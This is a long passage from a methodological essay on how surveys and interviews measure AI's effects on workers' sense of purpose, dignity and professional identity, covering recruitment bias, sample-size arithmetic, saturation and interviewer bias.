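An open survey question can reveal that a list of answer options is incomplete, and researchers can ask it of thousands of people anonymously at a reasonable cost. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Open-ended survey questions elicit people's first-order concerns*, recommend combining open and closed questions so that each can be used to check the other. Schuman and Presser thought that asking "why" after an important closed question was especially valuable, and a questionnaire can include that follow-up without an interviewer present.

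But one standard follow-up can't suit every answer. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), a schoolteacher in her forties writes that AI is "slowly taking over" human traits such as curiosity and creativity, and that adults must pass these on to children. Her answer is about her pupils, but she might also fear that her own job will become less worthwhile, or she might feel more needed than ever. Asking her "Can you say more?" would probably have led her to say more about the children. An interviewer could have asked what had changed in her classroom, and then followed up on her answer.

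The same formula can be used to compare neutral and leading questions in interviews. Suppose again that 40% of translators feel they have lost their clients' respect. Over an hour of neutral questions about recent jobs, nine in ten of those who do might bring it up, while only one in twenty of the others might say something similar out of politeness. The feeling would then come up in 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 39%, of interviews, which is close to the true share. If the interviewer instead asked everyone whether clients respect them less, the result could easily be the same 53% as in the survey, and the interviews would cost far more. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much a leading question could distort the result.

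Researchers could test this properly by randomly assigning 900 translators to three equal groups. One group would get a list of concerns that includes loss of professional identity, one would get an empty text box, and one would spend an hour with an interviewer who never raises the subject. Each group would have a margin of error of about six points. Three hundred hours of interviews would be expensive, which is partly why it is appealing to compare a poll such as Anthropic's with interviews conducted by a language model.

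If translators given the list chose loss of identity about as often as interviewed translators described it, polls would be missing the concern mainly because pollsters don't ask about it, and adding an item would largely solve the problem. If far more of the interviewed translators described it, the item might be too abstract for people to recognise their own experience in it, or the interviewers might have suggested the idea. The transcripts would show whether they had.

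## Surveys that ask about meaning, status and dignity

Several groups of researchers have now written surveys about the non-wage value of work, which some questionnaires leave out. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) describes a survey that asked more than 9,000 workers in nine countries about safety, comfort and autonomy as well as pay. More of them saw potential benefits from robots and AI in these areas than potential drawbacks, but their optimism is dated because they were judging the technology of 2024. More recent surveys also ask what people get from their work and what they would accept in its place.

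### What it would take to leave a job

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common carried out the survey, and the AI company Google DeepMind supported it. Julian Jacobs works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Jacobs used the answers to build a Work Values Index, which sorts workers into four profiles by their main motive.

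| Profile | What the worker mainly values | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning or contributing to society | About 33% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging and socialising | 23% |
| Status-driven | Recognition and prestige | 17% |

Nearly three quarters of workers therefore had a main motive other than pay. But each worker gets only one profile, which hides how much their other motives matter. A translator who loves difficult texts, likes her colleagues and needs the money could fall into any of three groups.

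Jacobs also asked workers how much guaranteed income it would take for them to leave their jobs. The offers came in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 120% of current salary. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would stay even for 120%.

The answers give a rough estimate of z in Korinek and Juelfs's model, the payment that would leave someone as well off without the job. For someone who earns £30,000, accepting 70% of their pay to leave implies a z of about £21,000, and refusing 120% implies a z above £36,000. The median answer was 70% among Transactional workers and 80% among Intrinsic workers, so the typical worker in either group would give up some income to stop working, as Korinek and Juelfs suspected most people would. But replacing lost wages in full would leave at least a fifth of workers worse off, judging by their answers.

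The two groups differ less than those medians suggest. After adjusting for income, occupation, personal characteristics and country, Jacobs found that Intrinsic workers wanted about two percentage points more than Transactional workers on average. Accounting for people who refused every offer raised the difference to five or six points. These refusals are hard to average because someone who would leave for 125% gives the same answer as someone who would never leave.

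Refusals were about equally common among low earners (21%), middle earners (18%) and high earners (22%), and slightly more common among white-collar workers (21%) than blue-collar workers (17%). The four profiles were also spread very evenly across incomes and occupations. Most of the interview studies cover professionals, but Jacobs's results are good evidence that the loss of meaning isn't only a problem for people with unusually interesting jobs.

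The profiles don't predict refusal very well. Nearly one in four Intrinsic workers turned down every offer, but these workers make up only a third of the total, so they account for about 40% of refusals (0.33 × 0.24 / 0.20). The rest came from people who mainly valued pay, company or status. An interviewer could ask whether a Transactional worker who refuses 120% of salary distrusts the promise of a guaranteed income or values something about the job that the index doesn't cover.

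Jacobs asked about leaving a job by choice, which is different from losing it. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviewed research on people who don't work, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. Their wellbeing depends partly on whether they chose to stop working, whether they can find the benefits of work elsewhere, and the social norms and safety nets around them. A worker who would gladly quit for 80% of salary might feel humiliated if an employer imposed the same deal, so more than a fifth of workers might feel worse off if AI took their jobs and the state replaced their wages.

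Jacobs also asked what people would do if they had the guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job. Those who valued their jobs for reasons besides money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something else similar to work. Those activities could preserve some of what they value about their jobs, unless that value depends, as in Gans's model, on machines being unable to do the same thing.

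### Asking about purpose and dignity

Elon University's national survey of US adults, published in October, used the word "dignity" in one of its questions. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 83% of respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. On the dignity question, 65% agreed that if AI took some of the meaning out of work, people would no longer feel they had purpose and dignity.

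The 65% is less informative than it looks. The statement begins with "if", so someone who expects AI to make work more interesting can still agree with it. It also combines purpose with dignity, although people can lose one and keep the other. And it describes "people" in general, so respondents could agree without worrying about their own work. Schuman and Presser's experiments also showed that people readily agree with whatever a statement says.

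The researchers also asked a more balanced question, whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives five years from now. In response, 34% of adults said harder and 26% said easier. The questions differ, but this result suggests that far fewer than 65% of Americans expect AI to seriously damage the meaning of people's lives.

The researchers also asked workers about themselves, and 70% said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, while 64% said it was that important to their personal identity. These workers have meaning or identity to lose as well as pay, but the figures don't measure how many expect that loss.

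The format of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the 70% in this survey and the one third of workers with an Intrinsic profile in Jacobs's survey, though the countries also differ. Elon's respondents could rate several things as very important, while Jacobs assigned each worker a single main motive. The two figures are therefore compatible, but a researcher could cite only the first to argue that work is central to people's lives, or only the second to play down its importance.

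Half of workers were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job, but only 40% were as confident that they would control their career path. Among all adults, 52% agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. Workers in the interview studies also often mentioned losing control, and this survey suggests that the fear extends well beyond the occupations those studies covered.

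Researchers can also ask people to explain their preferences. In April, TIME (2026) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, in which 52% preferred a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with guaranteed income. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes the reasons people gave for preferring guaranteed jobs and how widely others agreed with those reasons. CIP concludes that for these people work is mainly a source of identity, purpose and social connection.

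The agreement rates only weakly support that conclusion. The comment "Because working is part of my purpose in life" received 60% agreement, but one saying that a society without jobs would risk more crime and drug problems received 59%. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, suggested another explanation to TIME: people trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to give them a stable income.

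This preference for guaranteed jobs is compatible with Jacobs's finding that most people would leave their jobs if they kept their full salary. A person can want to stop working while everyone else carries on, and still not want to live in a society where nobody has to work.

### Rating the tasks within a job

Questions about a whole job can't show which parts of it people would miss. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead asked 202 US workers about particular tasks. They took the tasks from a US government database of occupations and kept the 171 that at least three workers knew very well. Workers rated each task from 1 to 5 on 33 items. Some items covered accomplishment, freedom or happiness, and others covered status, such as whether giving up the task could reduce the worker's influence.

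To cover more of the economy, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They then compared tasks with high and low exposure to AI, as measured by an index based on patents.

Only seven of the 33 items clearly differed between the two groups. The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. The status items and the item about whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile did not clearly differ.

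When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, the results held for six of the seven items, all except creativity. So the evidence that exposed tasks offer more freedom and happiness doesn't depend on the language model, but the evidence about creativity does. The average differences may also be small, because the researchers counted any statistically significant difference of at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale.

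The researchers warn of "mass demoralization" if AI takes over the tasks people enjoy most. Their results are a reason to watch for that but don't show that it is happening, because the ratings describe how workers feel about tasks and the patents indicate what AI might do. A designer might enjoy making page layouts and still be glad to have AI handle the resizing.

Between January and May 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations which tasks they wanted to give up to AI. Each worker began with a short spoken interview about their work and their views on AI, because the researchers thought talking would help people reflect more naturally than typing. Workers then rated how much they wanted AI to do tasks they knew, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before rating a task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and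 whether automating it might threaten their job.

Workers on balance favoured automating 46% of the 844 tasks, giving them an average rating above 3. Few tasks drew strong views on average, with 7% averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, which workers chose in 69% of the responses that rated a task 3 or higher.

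The researchers also had 52 AI experts rate how well AI could do the same tasks. They used the term "Automation 'Red Light' Zone" for tasks that AI could do but workers wanted to keep. An expert survey alone would have shown only that AI could do these tasks. The expert ratings are from early 2025 and are out of date, so the zone probably now includes more of the tasks that workers wanted to keep.

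The workers' spoken answers can be compared with surveys that offer a list of concerns. When Shao and colleagues asked "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?", 28% of workers expressed fear, concern or another negative feeling. Of those, 45% didn't trust AI to be accurate or capable, 23% feared it would replace them, and 16% said it lacked human qualities. This last group talked about losing the human touch, creative control or their say in decisions.

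These mention rates come to about 13%, 6% and 5% of all the workers. They probably underestimate how many people have each concern, because people tend to give practical answers when asked how they would use AI. Creative control could still matter a great deal to the few people who raise it in this setting.

Each worker both talked about their concerns and gave ratings, so researchers could check whether the people who talked about creative control also refused to hand over their creative tasks to AI. Shao and colleagues compared the spoken concerns with the ratings by sector rather than by worker, which is less precise.

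### From workers' words to a dignity scale

Dignity is difficult to measure with a single question because people may disagree about what the word means. *Validating the Workplace Dignity Scale* (Scott-Campbell and Williams, 2020) reports that, until recently, most research on dignity at work was ethnographic, meaning that researchers spent long periods observing workers and talking with them. *Development and validation of the workplace dignity scale* (Lucas and Thomas, 2018) presents an 18-item measure designed for use in surveys.

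The researchers held focus groups, or group interviews, with 62 people. Participants' descriptions in such groups help researchers draft survey items. Suppose the translator from the earlier example had taken part and said of her agency, "They used to ring me about things like that." A researcher might turn this into "People at work value my expertise." A nurse or a cashier could respond to that statement too, but it leaves out the phone calls and the 15 years the translator spent learning to spot mistakes.

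Lucas and Thomas also consulted a panel of 11 experts. Such panels usually look for draft items that are ambiguous, repetitive or off topic. Experts might disagree about an item such as "My employer pays me fairly", because low pay can be an insult but can also reflect a struggling business.

They then tested the scale in surveys of 401 and 542 people. Testing shows whether people who agree with one item also tend to agree with others that are supposed to measure the same thing. If they do, researchers can combine the items into a score, which is more reliable than the answer to any one of them because careless answers and misreadings partly cancel out. Suppose every pair of items has a correlation of r. The reliability of an average of k items, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

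k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.4, one item has a reliability of 0.40, but six items together have a reliability of 0.80. A full scale is therefore more reliable than a single question like the one about purpose and dignity in the Elon survey. High reliability doesn't prove that the items measure dignity, because six questions about liking one's boss would also produce consistent answers.

Scott-Campbell and Williams tested the scale again with 812 US workers, after registering their methods and analysis in advance. Workers gave highly consistent answers to the items in each of its two parts, dignity and indignity. But Lucas and Thomas's grouping of the items fitted the new data only reasonably well and failed some tests of fit. The scale is good enough to compare large groups, but small differences between parts of it may not mean much.

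A scale like this can record how workers feel about their jobs both before and after a change, which most interview studies can't do. Strich and colleagues interviewed the German loan consultants after software had already taken over their decisions, so the consultants had to remember how the job used to feel. The bank could have given them a dignity questionnaire before the change and again two years later, and compared their answers with those of staff at a bank that hadn't bought the software.

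A scale that works for every occupation leaves out the details of each one. An item such as "Agencies ring me about doubtful passages" would mean nothing to a cashier, so a general scale could not include it, even if it mattered more to translators than anything else. The general item about expertise might pick up some of a translator's loss, but averaging can hide it. If her answer to one of 18 items fell from 5 to 1 and her other answers stayed the same, her average would fall by only 0.22 points. A researcher could look at that item by itself, but would lose the reliability gained by combining items.

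### Missing questions or missing details

Surveys can clearly measure the non-wage value of work, and people's answers are somewhat consistent with one another. Jacobs's Intrinsic workers wanted more money to leave their jobs than Transactional workers did, and people who rated the same task for Ranjit and colleagues agreed moderately well about what it was like. Neither result would be likely if ideas such as purpose and freedom were too vague for a questionnaire. When a survey such as Pew's omits purpose or dignity, it is probably mainly because the pollsters chose to ask about other things.

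These surveys, however, mostly measure how much people have to lose or what they expect to happen to others. The 64% of workers in the Elon survey whose jobs are very important to their identity include people whose work AI may never change. The loan consultants and the radiation oncologists described changes that had already happened to them. A survey could ask about such changes too, for example whether AI has in the past year taken over a task that the worker was proud of doing well.

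A questionnaire written for one occupation can also capture some of the detail that a general one leaves out. Mao and Zheng's items about clients' respect for translators, for example, would make little sense in a survey of warehouse staff. Researchers have also developed a dignity scale for nurses. But researchers can't use the results of these questionnaires to compare translators with nurses.

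But researchers still have to know what to ask. They needed interviews to learn that the loan consultants' reactions depended on their previous jobs, and observation to learn that a dosimetrist was trying fewer plans. Once they know about something like this, they can use a questionnaire to find out how common it is.

Such questions can also upset respondents, as Ranjit and colleagues point out, by making them think about whether their work is undervalued or easy to automate. They could change the answers too, since someone who has just considered 33 aspects of a task may start to care about one they had never thought about before. Researchers could measure this effect by asking half the respondents an open question before the rating items and the other half the same question afterwards.

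## Who gets interviewed and what a small sample can show

Survey writers can learn from interviews which concerns to ask about, but only if the interviewers reach people who have those concerns. Nobody keeps a list of everyone whose job AI has changed, so researchers look for interviewees through employers, unions, professional networks, social media and earlier interviewees. Each route reaches some workers easily and misses others.

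### Recruiting through employers

An employer can introduce a researcher to people who do the same job with the same AI system, including some who would never answer an advertisement, but it can also choose which workers the researcher meets. Milanez (2023), in *The impact of AI on the workplace*, describes the largest project of this kind, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In 2021 and 2022, research teams in eight countries held 343 interviews, most of them for 96 case studies of AI in finance, manufacturing and a few other businesses. The systems inspected car bodies, sorted customers' emails and flagged suspicious payments. They came before ChatGPT, so the findings describe an earlier generation of AI, but the researchers were unusually open about how they found people to interview.

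Recruiting companies was slow. The teams approached them through their own contacts, LinkedIn, business associations, trade unions and the firms that sell AI software, and 90 companies eventually took part. Managers and AI developers were usually willing to talk, but when the teams asked to speak to workers, they often got no reply or heard that such interviews would add nothing. Manufacturers said that factory staff could not easily leave their work or find a room for a video call.

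Only 57 of the 343 interviews (17%) were with workers, and another 32 (9%) were with union or works council representatives. Managers, personnel staff and the people in charge of introducing AI gave 60% of the interviews. There were fewer interviews with workers than case studies, and in Ireland the team interviewed two workers across 16 cases. Companies also suggested which of their AI systems to study, and several teams warned that some companies might have picked systems that made them look good.

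The consequences are clearest for older workers. Interviewees at several companies described them as sceptical about AI and slow to adapt, but no older worker gave a first-hand account of this scepticism. Milanez warns that the managers and developers may have been projecting their own prejudices. At one company, AI software replaced manual control of a machine that straightens steel rods for oil drilling. A production manager said the company had deliberately kept its existing workers away from the new machines "in order to avoid conflicts" and hired young people to run them. About 80% of the workers from the old machine moved to other departments and the rest retired. The manager said they were attached to the traditional way of working. One of those workers might have explained it differently, saying that he was good at straightening rods but was no longer needed for it.

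### Where the OECD's interviews and surveys agree

The OECD also surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 employers in seven of the eight countries in early 2022. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) report the results in a paper also called *The impact of AI on the workplace*. As Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, the polling firm telephoned managers at companies with at least 20 employees but found the workers through paid online panels. The workers therefore didn't need their employer's permission to take part.

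Milanez calls the interview and survey findings "surprisingly aligned", which is fair for working conditions. Interviewees often said that AI had taken over tedious or dangerous tasks, and most of the surveyed workers who used AI said they enjoyed their jobs more. Both methods also found that work had become more intense. This agreement makes it less likely that the positive findings resulted from employers choosing the interviewees. However, the researchers wrote the interview guides and the survey questions in close consultation, so a concern they overlooked in one could easily be missing from the other.

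The evidence on job losses is less consistent. In 77% of the case studies, AI had not changed the number of jobs in the occupation it affected most. In the other 23%, the number fell, but the companies moved people elsewhere or waited for them to leave instead of dismissing them. Yet among surveyed workers whose companies had adopted AI, 20% in finance and 15% in manufacturing said they knew someone at their company who had lost their job because of AI.

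These figures measure different things, since hundreds of people may know the same dismissed colleague, and each case study covered one AI system for up to a year after its introduction. Even so, 96 cases with hardly any dismissals are difficult to reconcile with one worker in five or six knowing somebody who was dismissed. Most employers surveyed said AI had not changed how many people they employed, which is closer to what the case studies found. The two may agree partly because both relied heavily on managers. A union representative at a Canadian financial company told the interviewers that redundancies did happen there, usually a handful at a time, and that they could add up.

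Wages had stayed the same in 84% of the case studies, while 42% of surveyed workers in finance and 41% in manufacturing expected AI to lower wages over the next ten years. Both results can be true because the interviewees were describing what had already happened, while the survey respondents were predicting.

The survey also recorded workers' fears, which a manager could not have reported for them. Broecke (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, reports that about 20% of workers were very or extremely worried about losing their job within ten years. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that three in five were worried, presumably counting milder worry as well.

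### Unions, networks and referrals

A union can put researchers in touch with workers without the employer knowing, which helps if the complaint is about the employer, but it cannot reach people who never joined. In *AI and the Future of Work*, De Leon, Griffin and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that about 16% of American journalists at news outlets belong to a union and that 34% of American journalists are freelance or self-employed.

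Union officials may also have different priorities from their members. De Leon and colleagues at Columbia University interviewed nine healthcare workers soon after a New York nurses' strike that included demands about AI. A psychiatric social worker knew about the demands but had not looked into them. A physician assistant had never heard of any group in her hospital discussing AI, and a nurse said unions were concentrating on staffing, wages and benefits. A researcher who interviewed only union negotiators would probably have concluded that AI mattered much more to hospital staff than it did to these nine.

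The Columbia study also shows who professional networks leave out. It drew on more than 40 interviews in healthcare, media, entertainment and education. The researchers particularly wanted to hear from administrative and entry-level staff, who are more exposed to automation and have less say in how employers introduce it, but found them the hardest to reach. The interviewees tended to have ties to unions, professional associations or academic settings, and some were organisers already engaged with AI. The nine people interviewed about the media included professors, policy experts and researchers as well as journalists. News coverage was little help in filling the gap, since 117 of the 148 articles the researchers analysed quoted no affected worker.

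As a result, some of the workers most at risk appear only in other people's accounts. The journalists were confident that AI could not replace their reporting in the field, their sources or their editorial judgment. A foreign correspondent named fact-checkers, support staff and "entry-level journalists without a following" as vulnerable. A fact-checker might agree about the danger but disagree about what would be lost.

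De Leon and colleagues' most relevant finding for professional identity is that people's worries reflected what their profession stands for. Healthcare workers worried about patients' safety and journalists about credibility as well as pay. Entertainment workers worried about who owns creative work, and teachers about whether students would still think for themselves. This is good evidence that many concerns go beyond pay. But the finding has the same weakness, because people with strong ties to a profession are probably the most likely to describe their worries in its terms, and other workers, such as hospital receptionists, might have talked about paying rent instead.

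Recruiting outside the workplace can still reveal things that workers would not tell an employer. The physician assistant said her hospital had banned ChatGPT on its computers, so she looked things up on her phone. She might not have mentioned this in an interview that the hospital had arranged.

Researchers can use social media to reach freelancers and people who have left an occupation. But people with a story to tell are more likely to answer a post such as "Has AI changed your job?" than people who adapted without much trouble. Referrals, where each interviewee suggests others, are useful for sensitive subjects because a friend can vouch for the researcher. But people tend to suggest colleagues who resemble them and with whom they are still in touch. If a translator suggests three friends from the same agency, the researcher may end up with four accounts of one agency's rates.

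Employers are likely to steer researchers towards satisfied workers, while a public appeal is likely to attract dissatisfied ones. A concern raised by both groups is therefore more convincing than one raised in twice as many interviews with only one of them.

### People who have already left

Green and colleagues point out that the OECD's interviews and surveys both cover only people who still had jobs after their companies adopted AI. Most interviewees in other studies were also still working in the occupation they talked about. If losing the work is what damages professional identity, these studies left out the people most likely to be harmed.

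Suppose 1,000 people worked in an occupation before AI arrived and 300 of them have since left. Of those 300, 60% feel they have lost their professional identity, compared with 30% of the 700 who stayed. That is 180 leavers and 210 stayers, or 39% of the original 1,000. A researcher who interviews only stayers will get about 30%. Interviewing 500 stayers instead of 20 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low because it leaves out the people who left.

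The size of the error depends on how many people left and how much they differ from those who stayed:

error = share who left × (rate among leavers − rate among stayers)

In this example, the error is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 9 percentage points. Interviewing only stayers can also overstate the problem. If only 10% of the leavers felt the loss, perhaps because most had found work they liked better, the true figure would be 24%, lower than the figure for stayers. Interviews with stayers can't show whether their answers understate or overstate the problem.

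Including leavers solves the problem only if the researcher also knows how many there are. A researcher who interviewed 20 leavers and 20 stayers would find the loss in about 12 of the leavers and 6 of the stayers, or 45% overall. That figure is too high because leavers are half of the interviewees but only 30% of the original workforce. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes brings it back to 39%.

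Interviews with dismissed workers miss the people who lose out because they are never hired. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs* reports that companies in the case studies overwhelmingly cut staff by not replacing people who left. A Canadian maker of car parts, for example, automated the cutting of metal moulds with AI software and reduced its workforce through planned retirements, so a researcher would find no dismissed workers to interview there. Part of the loss would fall on young people the company would otherwise have hired, who may never learn that the jobs existed. A journalist in the Columbia study described the same thing in the media, where fewer entry-level vacancies meant there was "no talent pipeline".

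A better starting point is a list of people who held the job before AI arrived, such as every translator an agency used in 2022. The researcher would then try to trace all of them, whatever they do now. Some would not reply, and they might be doing unusually badly or well, but the researcher would know how many were missing.

### The chance of hearing a concern once

A small sample can be enough to discover a concern, even if it is far too small to measure how common it is. If a share p of an occupation has the concern, the chance that one randomly chosen worker doesn't have it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n workers has it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of hearing it at least once is therefore

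1 − (1 − p)^n

With a concern that 10% of workers have and 20 interviews, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

| Share who have the concern | Chance with 10 interviews | Chance with 20 interviews | Chance with 40 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% | 149 |

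Twenty interviews will almost certainly reveal any feeling shared by a fifth of the workers in an occupation, but they have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a concern held by one worker in 20.

The formula assumes that the researcher draws people independently and at random from the whole occupation, and that everyone who has the concern mentions it. Real studies seldom meet any of these conditions.

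If only half of the people with a concern mention it, a concern that 10% hold will come up in about 5% of interviews. The chance of hearing it at least once in 20 interviews falls from 88% to 64%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59 interviews instead of 29. This matters for embarrassing subjects, such as feeling humiliated or secretly using AI.

Recruiting interviewees through referrals yields less independent information. Suppose the 20 interviewees are five groups of four friends, and friends always share concerns. The researcher then has only five independent responses, and the chance of finding a concern that 10% of workers hold drops from 88% to 41%. Real friends don't agree about everything, so the true chance would be between those two figures.

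The worst case is a group that recruitment can't reach. If only people who have left an occupation feel a particular loss, a researcher who interviews only people still in it almost certainly won't hear about that loss, however many interviews they do.

A public appeal that attracts worried workers produces a biased sample, but it will probably reveal rare worries sooner than a random sample would. Such interviews are a sensible way to choose survey questions, but they can't show what share of all workers are worried.

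By the same arithmetic, a small sample can miss a common concern. De Leon and colleagues report that losing jobs to AI did not emerge as a major concern in their nine healthcare interviews. Even if the nine had been a random sample and none of them had feared for their job, as many as 28% of healthcare workers could have had that fear. At that rate, about one in 20 random samples of nine would include no one who had it. The sample also included several people who care for patients in person, and a unit clerk in it thought administrative jobs like hers were easier to automate than nursing.

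### Why "8 out of 20" says so little

Interview studies often report how many people raised a theme. Suppose 8 of 20 translators describe a loss of professional identity. That is 40% of the sample, but even if the 20 were chosen at random, the share among all translators could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. This range is a 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simple margin of error used for polls.

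Like a poll's margin of error, the range accounts only for chance, not for the bias that can arise when the sample misses workers who have left, the employer chooses the interviewees, or people keep quiet.

Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. If 8 of 20 junior translators and 12 of 20 senior ones describe the loss, the ranges are 22% to 61% and 39% to 78%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed only eight doctors, and half expected less credit for their work with AI. By the same calculation, the share of all doctors who expect this could be anywhere from 22% to 78%, even if the eight had been a random sample.

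AI left the number of jobs unchanged in 77% of the OECD's 96 case studies. This figure is best read as a description of those cases, because the companies had to agree to take part and often suggested which AI system to study. With random sampling, the range for all workplaces would be about 68% to 84%, but because these cases weren't randomly sampled, the true share could lie well outside it. Milanez states that the cases are not representative and describes them as examples of how changes are playing out.

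Counts still help readers check an author's claims. "Most translators felt" could mean 11 out of 20 or 19 out of 20, and a count shows which. Readers can also see from a count whether only one person expressed the view in a striking quotation.

### When new interviews add nothing new

Many researchers stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new themes. In practice, this usually means several interviews in a row have added none.

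Twelve interviews give good evidence about common concerns. If 40% of the people being recruited have a concern, and those who have it would mention it, the chance that 12 independent interviews all miss it is about 0.2%. For a concern that 5% have, the chance is 54%. If the researcher then holds three more interviews as a check, the chance that these miss it too is 86%. Three interviews without a new theme are therefore very weak evidence that no rare concerns remain.

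Saturation also depends on how broadly the analyst defines a theme. A researcher who labels everything about clients, managers and colleagues as "recognition" may stop finding new themes after six interviews. If the researcher instead treats an agency that stopped phoning and a client who called the machine's draft "nearly finished" as two different themes, new ones may keep appearing however many people are interviewed.

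Saturation also applies only to the kind of people the researcher has interviewed. At the German bank that Strich and colleagues studied, a researcher who interviewed only veteran loan consultants might have reached saturation after a dozen conversations without meeting any of the newcomers who felt promoted.

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who write about how to analyse interviews, object to the idea of saturation itself because analysts partly create themes by deciding what matters in a transcript. Someone who rereads the first interview after the twentieth may see a theme they had missed, without having collected anything new. Finding no new themes may then mean only that the analyst has settled on a way of reading the transcripts.

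This is a strong objection to treating saturation as proof that a study is complete. But researchers still need a reason to stop interviewing, and funders want to know the number of interviews before the work begins. Reports would be more informative if researchers used the detection formula to calculate how rare a concern would have to be for the study to have probably missed it.

### Cases instead of samples

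These calculations treat interviewees as a sample for estimating something about an occupation. The sociologist Mario Small argues that interviews should instead be treated as cases, which are meant to explain how something happens. On this view, 20 interviews with translators shouldn't be judged by whether they are enough to represent all translators.

The loan consultants illustrate the difference. A researcher might interview a veteran who feels diminished because the software now approves the loans. One possible explanation is that consultants' professional identity suffers when software makes the decision. The researcher then looks for a case that could prove this wrong, and finds a newcomer who can't make the decision either but is proud of the job. The explanation has to change, perhaps to say that the damage comes from losing a power the consultant once had. The next person to interview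 might be a veteran who always hated turning customers down. If she is relieved, the explanation has to change again.

A random sample of three consultants might have contained three similar veterans. The researcher learns more about the cause from the same number of interviews by choosing each case for what it could show. The interviews produce an account of when and why the loss occurs, which a survey could then test on thousands of people.

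One well-documented case can refute a sweeping claim. A consultant who kept his salary but lost his sense of purpose when AI took over his main task is enough to disprove the claim that workers lose nothing if their pay stays the same. This is true however many workers are like him, but a government deciding how much to spend on them would need to know the number.

Under the logic of cases, a researcher who likes an explanation may stop looking for people who could contradict it, and readers usually can't see whom the researcher decided not to interview. It is also unclear what a count like "8 out of 20" means if the researcher chose the fifteenth interviewee because the first fourteen were too alike.

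A researcher who wants to know whether losing an occupation harms people more than losing its main task has to find people who left the occupation and compare them with people who stayed. Interviews with a few former consultants could begin to provide that comparison, but another 50 interviews with consultants who stayed would not.

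## How interviewers and analysts shape the findings

Two researchers could interview the same former loan consultants and reach different conclusions. A consultant might tell a stranger from a university things she would never tell someone from the bank, and the researchers might follow up on different remarks. They might also interpret the same transcript differently, with one seeing injured pride and the other seeing worry about promotion. Survey researchers have studied such influences for nearly a century, and two of their earliest studies were about poverty and labour.

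### Rice's charity applicants and Katz's workers

Stuart Rice's "Contagious Bias in the Interview" (1929) was the first published study of interviewer bias, according to *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a report by the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago that summarises it. Twelve interviewers spoke to 2,000 applicants for public charity in New York City. They recorded why each man said he was destitute and why they thought he was. Rice knew the leanings of two of the twelve, both skilled interviewers from social agencies, and compared the two.

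The two interviewers differed most in their own explanations, with one giving a particular cause for 29% of the men and the other giving it for 73%. In the men's own answers, the largest gap was 11% against 34%. Both gaps fitted the interviewers' known leanings, so Rice concluded that the interviewers had passed their bias on to the men.

NORC was not convinced, because an interviewer who expects a certain answer may also hear it in a vague reply, or write down only that part of a longer one, without influencing the man at all. Rice did not report how the questions were worded or what the other ten interviewers found, and he said the differences he did report were probably the largest. But if the twelve interviewers shared the work equally, each saw about 167 men, and chance would hardly ever produce a 23-point gap between groups of that size. The interviewers probably affected the results,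 though the study can't show whether they changed what the men said or only recorded it differently.

Daniel Katz's 1942 study had a better design. He sent two groups of interviewers to similar working-class areas of Pittsburgh, where each group questioned about 600 people. One group had nine white-collar interviewers, five of them regulars from the Gallup poll. The other had eleven wage workers who had never interviewed before. Both groups asked the same closed questions about labour, government ownership and foreign policy.

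The white-collar interviewers almost always found more conservative opinions, especially on labour. On one labour question the gap was 18 points. It was wider when the person interviewed belonged to a union or had a relative who did.

Some of the gap came from who was interviewed. The interviewers chose their own respondents within quotas, and the white-collar interviewers tended to pick slightly better-off people. That alone doesn't easily explain why the gap grew among union families, who may have been more guarded with a middle-class stranger. The comments the interviewers wrote down also suggest the wage workers had better rapport with respondents than the inexperienced white-collar interviewers did. NORC thought the study probably understated the effect of class, because the "working-class" group included four clerical workers and two people with some college education.

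Neither study shows which answers were true. The white-collar interviewers may have made workers sound more conservative than they were, or the interviewers who were wage workers themselves may have made them sound more radical. The same doubt applies to interviews about AI, where the interviewer is often an academic and the worker may be a call centre agent.

### The wish to make a good impression

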